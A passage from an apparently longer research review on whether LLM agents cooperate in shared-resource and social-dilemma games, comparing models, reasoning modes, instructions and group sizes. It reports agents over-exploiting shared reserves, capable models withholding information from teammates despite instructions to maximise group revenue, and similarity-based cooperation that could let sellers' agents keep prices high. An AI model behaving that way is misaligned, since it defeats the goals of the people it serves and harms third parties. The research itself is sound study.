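| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after the first discussion when DeepSeek-V3 was in the majority. In the other mixed groups, the lake's fish stock usually collapsed before any discussion. A single GPT-4o-mini was also enough to ruin groups with four copies of GPT-4-turbo, which survived less than four months on average. Groups of copies therefore do not generally cooperate more than mixed groups, because all the copies share the same good judgement or the same mistakes.

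Curvo and colleagues also tested a mathematically equivalent game in which housemates must remove rubbish before their home becomes unliveable. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B had all ruined the lake within two months, but all four kept the house liveable for the full year. The agents talked about taking turns, which they had not discussed when fishing. The researchers suggest that models, like people, may try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, or may have learned from human writing that housemates share chores. Either way, success in one of these games is poor evidence of how a model would manage a road.

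Translating the lake game into Japanese had a smaller effect. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted all 12 months but caught 28% less, and GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12.

### A shared energy reserve

More recent models have failed a test that resembles Bauer's idea for sharing power. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as electricity users with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each agent was instructed to keep its own service running. It could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw on that reserve or reduce its own demand. Agents could not communicate or see what others had taken.

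Like a fish stock, the reserve refilled fastest at a medium level, and running it very low damaged its capacity. The researchers varied only how fast it refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when the fastest possible refill covered their demand, but took too much when demand exceeded that refill by 10% or 20%. At 20%, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, and the agents' own service later got worse.

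Self-interest does not explain this result, because the researchers calculated that purely selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the reserve. In the calculations, selfish users drained it only when they gave the future less weight. The models behaved like impatient agents, although their instructions included continuity as a goal. Concern for the other users might have helped, but so might better planning. The ban on communication probably made the task harder, given how much talking had helped in GovSim.

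Researchers have also tried language models as traffic-signal controllers. *SimTIO* (2026) describes LLMLight, which chooses the next green light from a structured description of the traffic, and CoLLMLight, which extends this to cooperative control of a whole network. A review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports using such models to interpret incidents, explain decisions and suggest strategies, but does not find that they control signals better than max-pressure or specialised learning programs. Success on a single operator's network also would not show that rival cities' models would share road space.

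### Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models that reason before answering cooperate less, even though poor planning causes some of these failures. In the paper's main game, four players each choose whether to put their points into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back, and each of the other three gains half a point. A selfish player contributes nothing, while one with a concern weight above 1/3 contributes everything.

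GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58%. Li and Shirado also compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Common fund |
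|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The drop was smallest for Claude, and only the Claude comparison switched reasoning on in the same model. The other three compared separately trained versions, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The GPT-4o experiment avoids this problem but tested only one model.

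Over ten rounds of the fund game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. Owners who compared agents within a mixed group would therefore choose o1, and they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar contrast over 15 rounds with seven agents. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the fund grew by a factor of 1.6. Under these conditions, contributing to a fund that all seven share requires a higher concern weight, above 0.56. Each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

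| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The reasoning models gave less than the others, but o3-mini gave more as its reasoning effort increased. That trend is uncertain because the researchers ran the highest setting only once, but it still counts against the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the opposite.

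Experiments on newer models give less support to a simple link between reasoning and defection. When Tewolde and colleagues offered no contracts or other aids to cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, even Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The researchers speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models. Defecting also fitted the models' instructions to maximise their own points.

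In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games of several rounds. Affonso tested two models both with and without reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

Reasoning seems to make models more responsive to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 generally gave more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Greater responsiveness reduces cooperation in a one-off dilemma but should increase it when a partner can retaliate or a contract rewards restraint.

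Incentives don't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping one another and were all told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. The researchers automated one side of the agents' communication to check whether incompetence was to blame, and concluded that some of the failures were due to a lack of cooperation.

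### What changes with the model, the instructions and the group

Upgrading to a newer model can change how often a system cooperates. In Affonso's study, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

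Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5%, but it can't be compared fairly with GPT-5 Nano. The most advanced models played only against scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination. The smaller models also played against one another, so they faced many uncooperative partners.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested strategies that three models wrote under instructions using words such as "altruistic" or "selfish". It measured how often each strategy cooperated across all possible sequences of the other players' moves in short four-player games.

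| Model | Common fund, collective → selfish wording | Shared resource, collective → selfish wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 8% | 51% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% → 9% | 67% → 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% → 14% | 33% → 12% |

Collective instructions were not always enough in large groups. With four players, Gemini's strategies managed the shared resource well whatever the mix of instructions. With 64 players, welfare was only halfway between the lowest and highest possible levels, even when every strategy came from a collective instruction.

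Group size also mattered in the study's simulation of users who imitate one another. Welfare in the shared-resource game ended at 91% of the possible range in groups of four and at 15% in groups of 64. The researchers think small groups do better because some happen to contain only cooperators, and their success attracts imitators. A group of 64 almost always includes a selfish member. A road network is closer to the large groups, and its users usually can't negotiate.

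Models also respond to what they believe about a partner. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner was to them before a one-off prisoner's dilemma. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may have a reason to cooperate, because its choice is evidence of what the partner will do. Suppose the partner matches the agent's choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects. In the traffic game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*b* on average and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates if *b* exceeds 1/3. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because the agent's choice does not cause the partner's.

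Six of the nine models always defected when told their similarity to their partner was 0% and always cooperated when told it was 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves, so their cooperation is not a sign of concern for the partner.

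Cooperation based on similarity could be useful when many owners rent the same model, though it could equally help sellers' agents keep prices high. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that the researchers had based on random noise, so a rival could easily win their cooperation by falsely claiming to be similar. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than one partner.

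### Recitation or a real disposition?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat the expected answer. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes a strong form of this argument in its title, claiming that an observer can't distinguish behaviour that arises among models from repetition of their training data. A model that answers "cooperate" from memory in a familiar game may behave quite differently when it has to time traffic lights.

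The simplest precaution is to rename the choices. Affonso used random pairs of letters, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also changes how the payoffs are presented, and offers choices such as yellow or blue. *Corrupted by Reasoning* retold its game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and both models behaved largely as before. In the rubbish version of the lake game, however, the new story reversed several models' results.

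Another approach is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer, "defect", is wrong. In the harmony game, cooperating is a player's best choice whatever the partner does, so a model that merely repeated the familiar answer would fail. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports that its three reasoning models cooperated every time in this game, while the non-reasoning models did not. The reasoning models evidently responded to the payoffs, although the researchers ran each condition only once per model.

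*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies the same principle to a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It varies the risk of that loss and compares each model's choices with the best response to fixed partners. It also checks for choices that leave the model worse off than an alternative would, whatever the others do. A model that contributes the same amount at every level of risk is probably following a habit.

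Some models do not even have a consistent tendency to cooperate or defect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one dilemma, Llama-4-Scout, answering without reasoning, cooperated 0.7% of the time when it saw two past rounds, 99.3% when it saw three, and never when it saw five. Testing it at only one of these settings would have been very misleading.

The concern weight suggests a stricter test. In a common-fund game with *n* players and a fund that grows by a factor *m*, contributing is worthwhile for an agent whose weight exceeds

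(*n* − *m*) / (*m* × (*n* − 1)).

Researchers could vary *m*, find the value at which a model starts to contribute, and calculate the weight this implies. If the model has a stable disposition, the same weight should predict its choices on the lake, in the rubbish story and at a boundary between two traffic districts. Repeating the test after an update would show whether the update had changed the disposition.

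Affonso told models that each game would last ten rounds, so no player could retaliate for a defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish agent with good foresight would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

A fixed concern weight does not describe Claude's behaviour well either. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator would also make it cooperate with a defector. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, which looks more like a preference for reciprocating. Affonso points out that the model may also have failed to work out that the last round is different. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that the model can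 identify the most profitable last move when asked, and then see whether it still cooperates.
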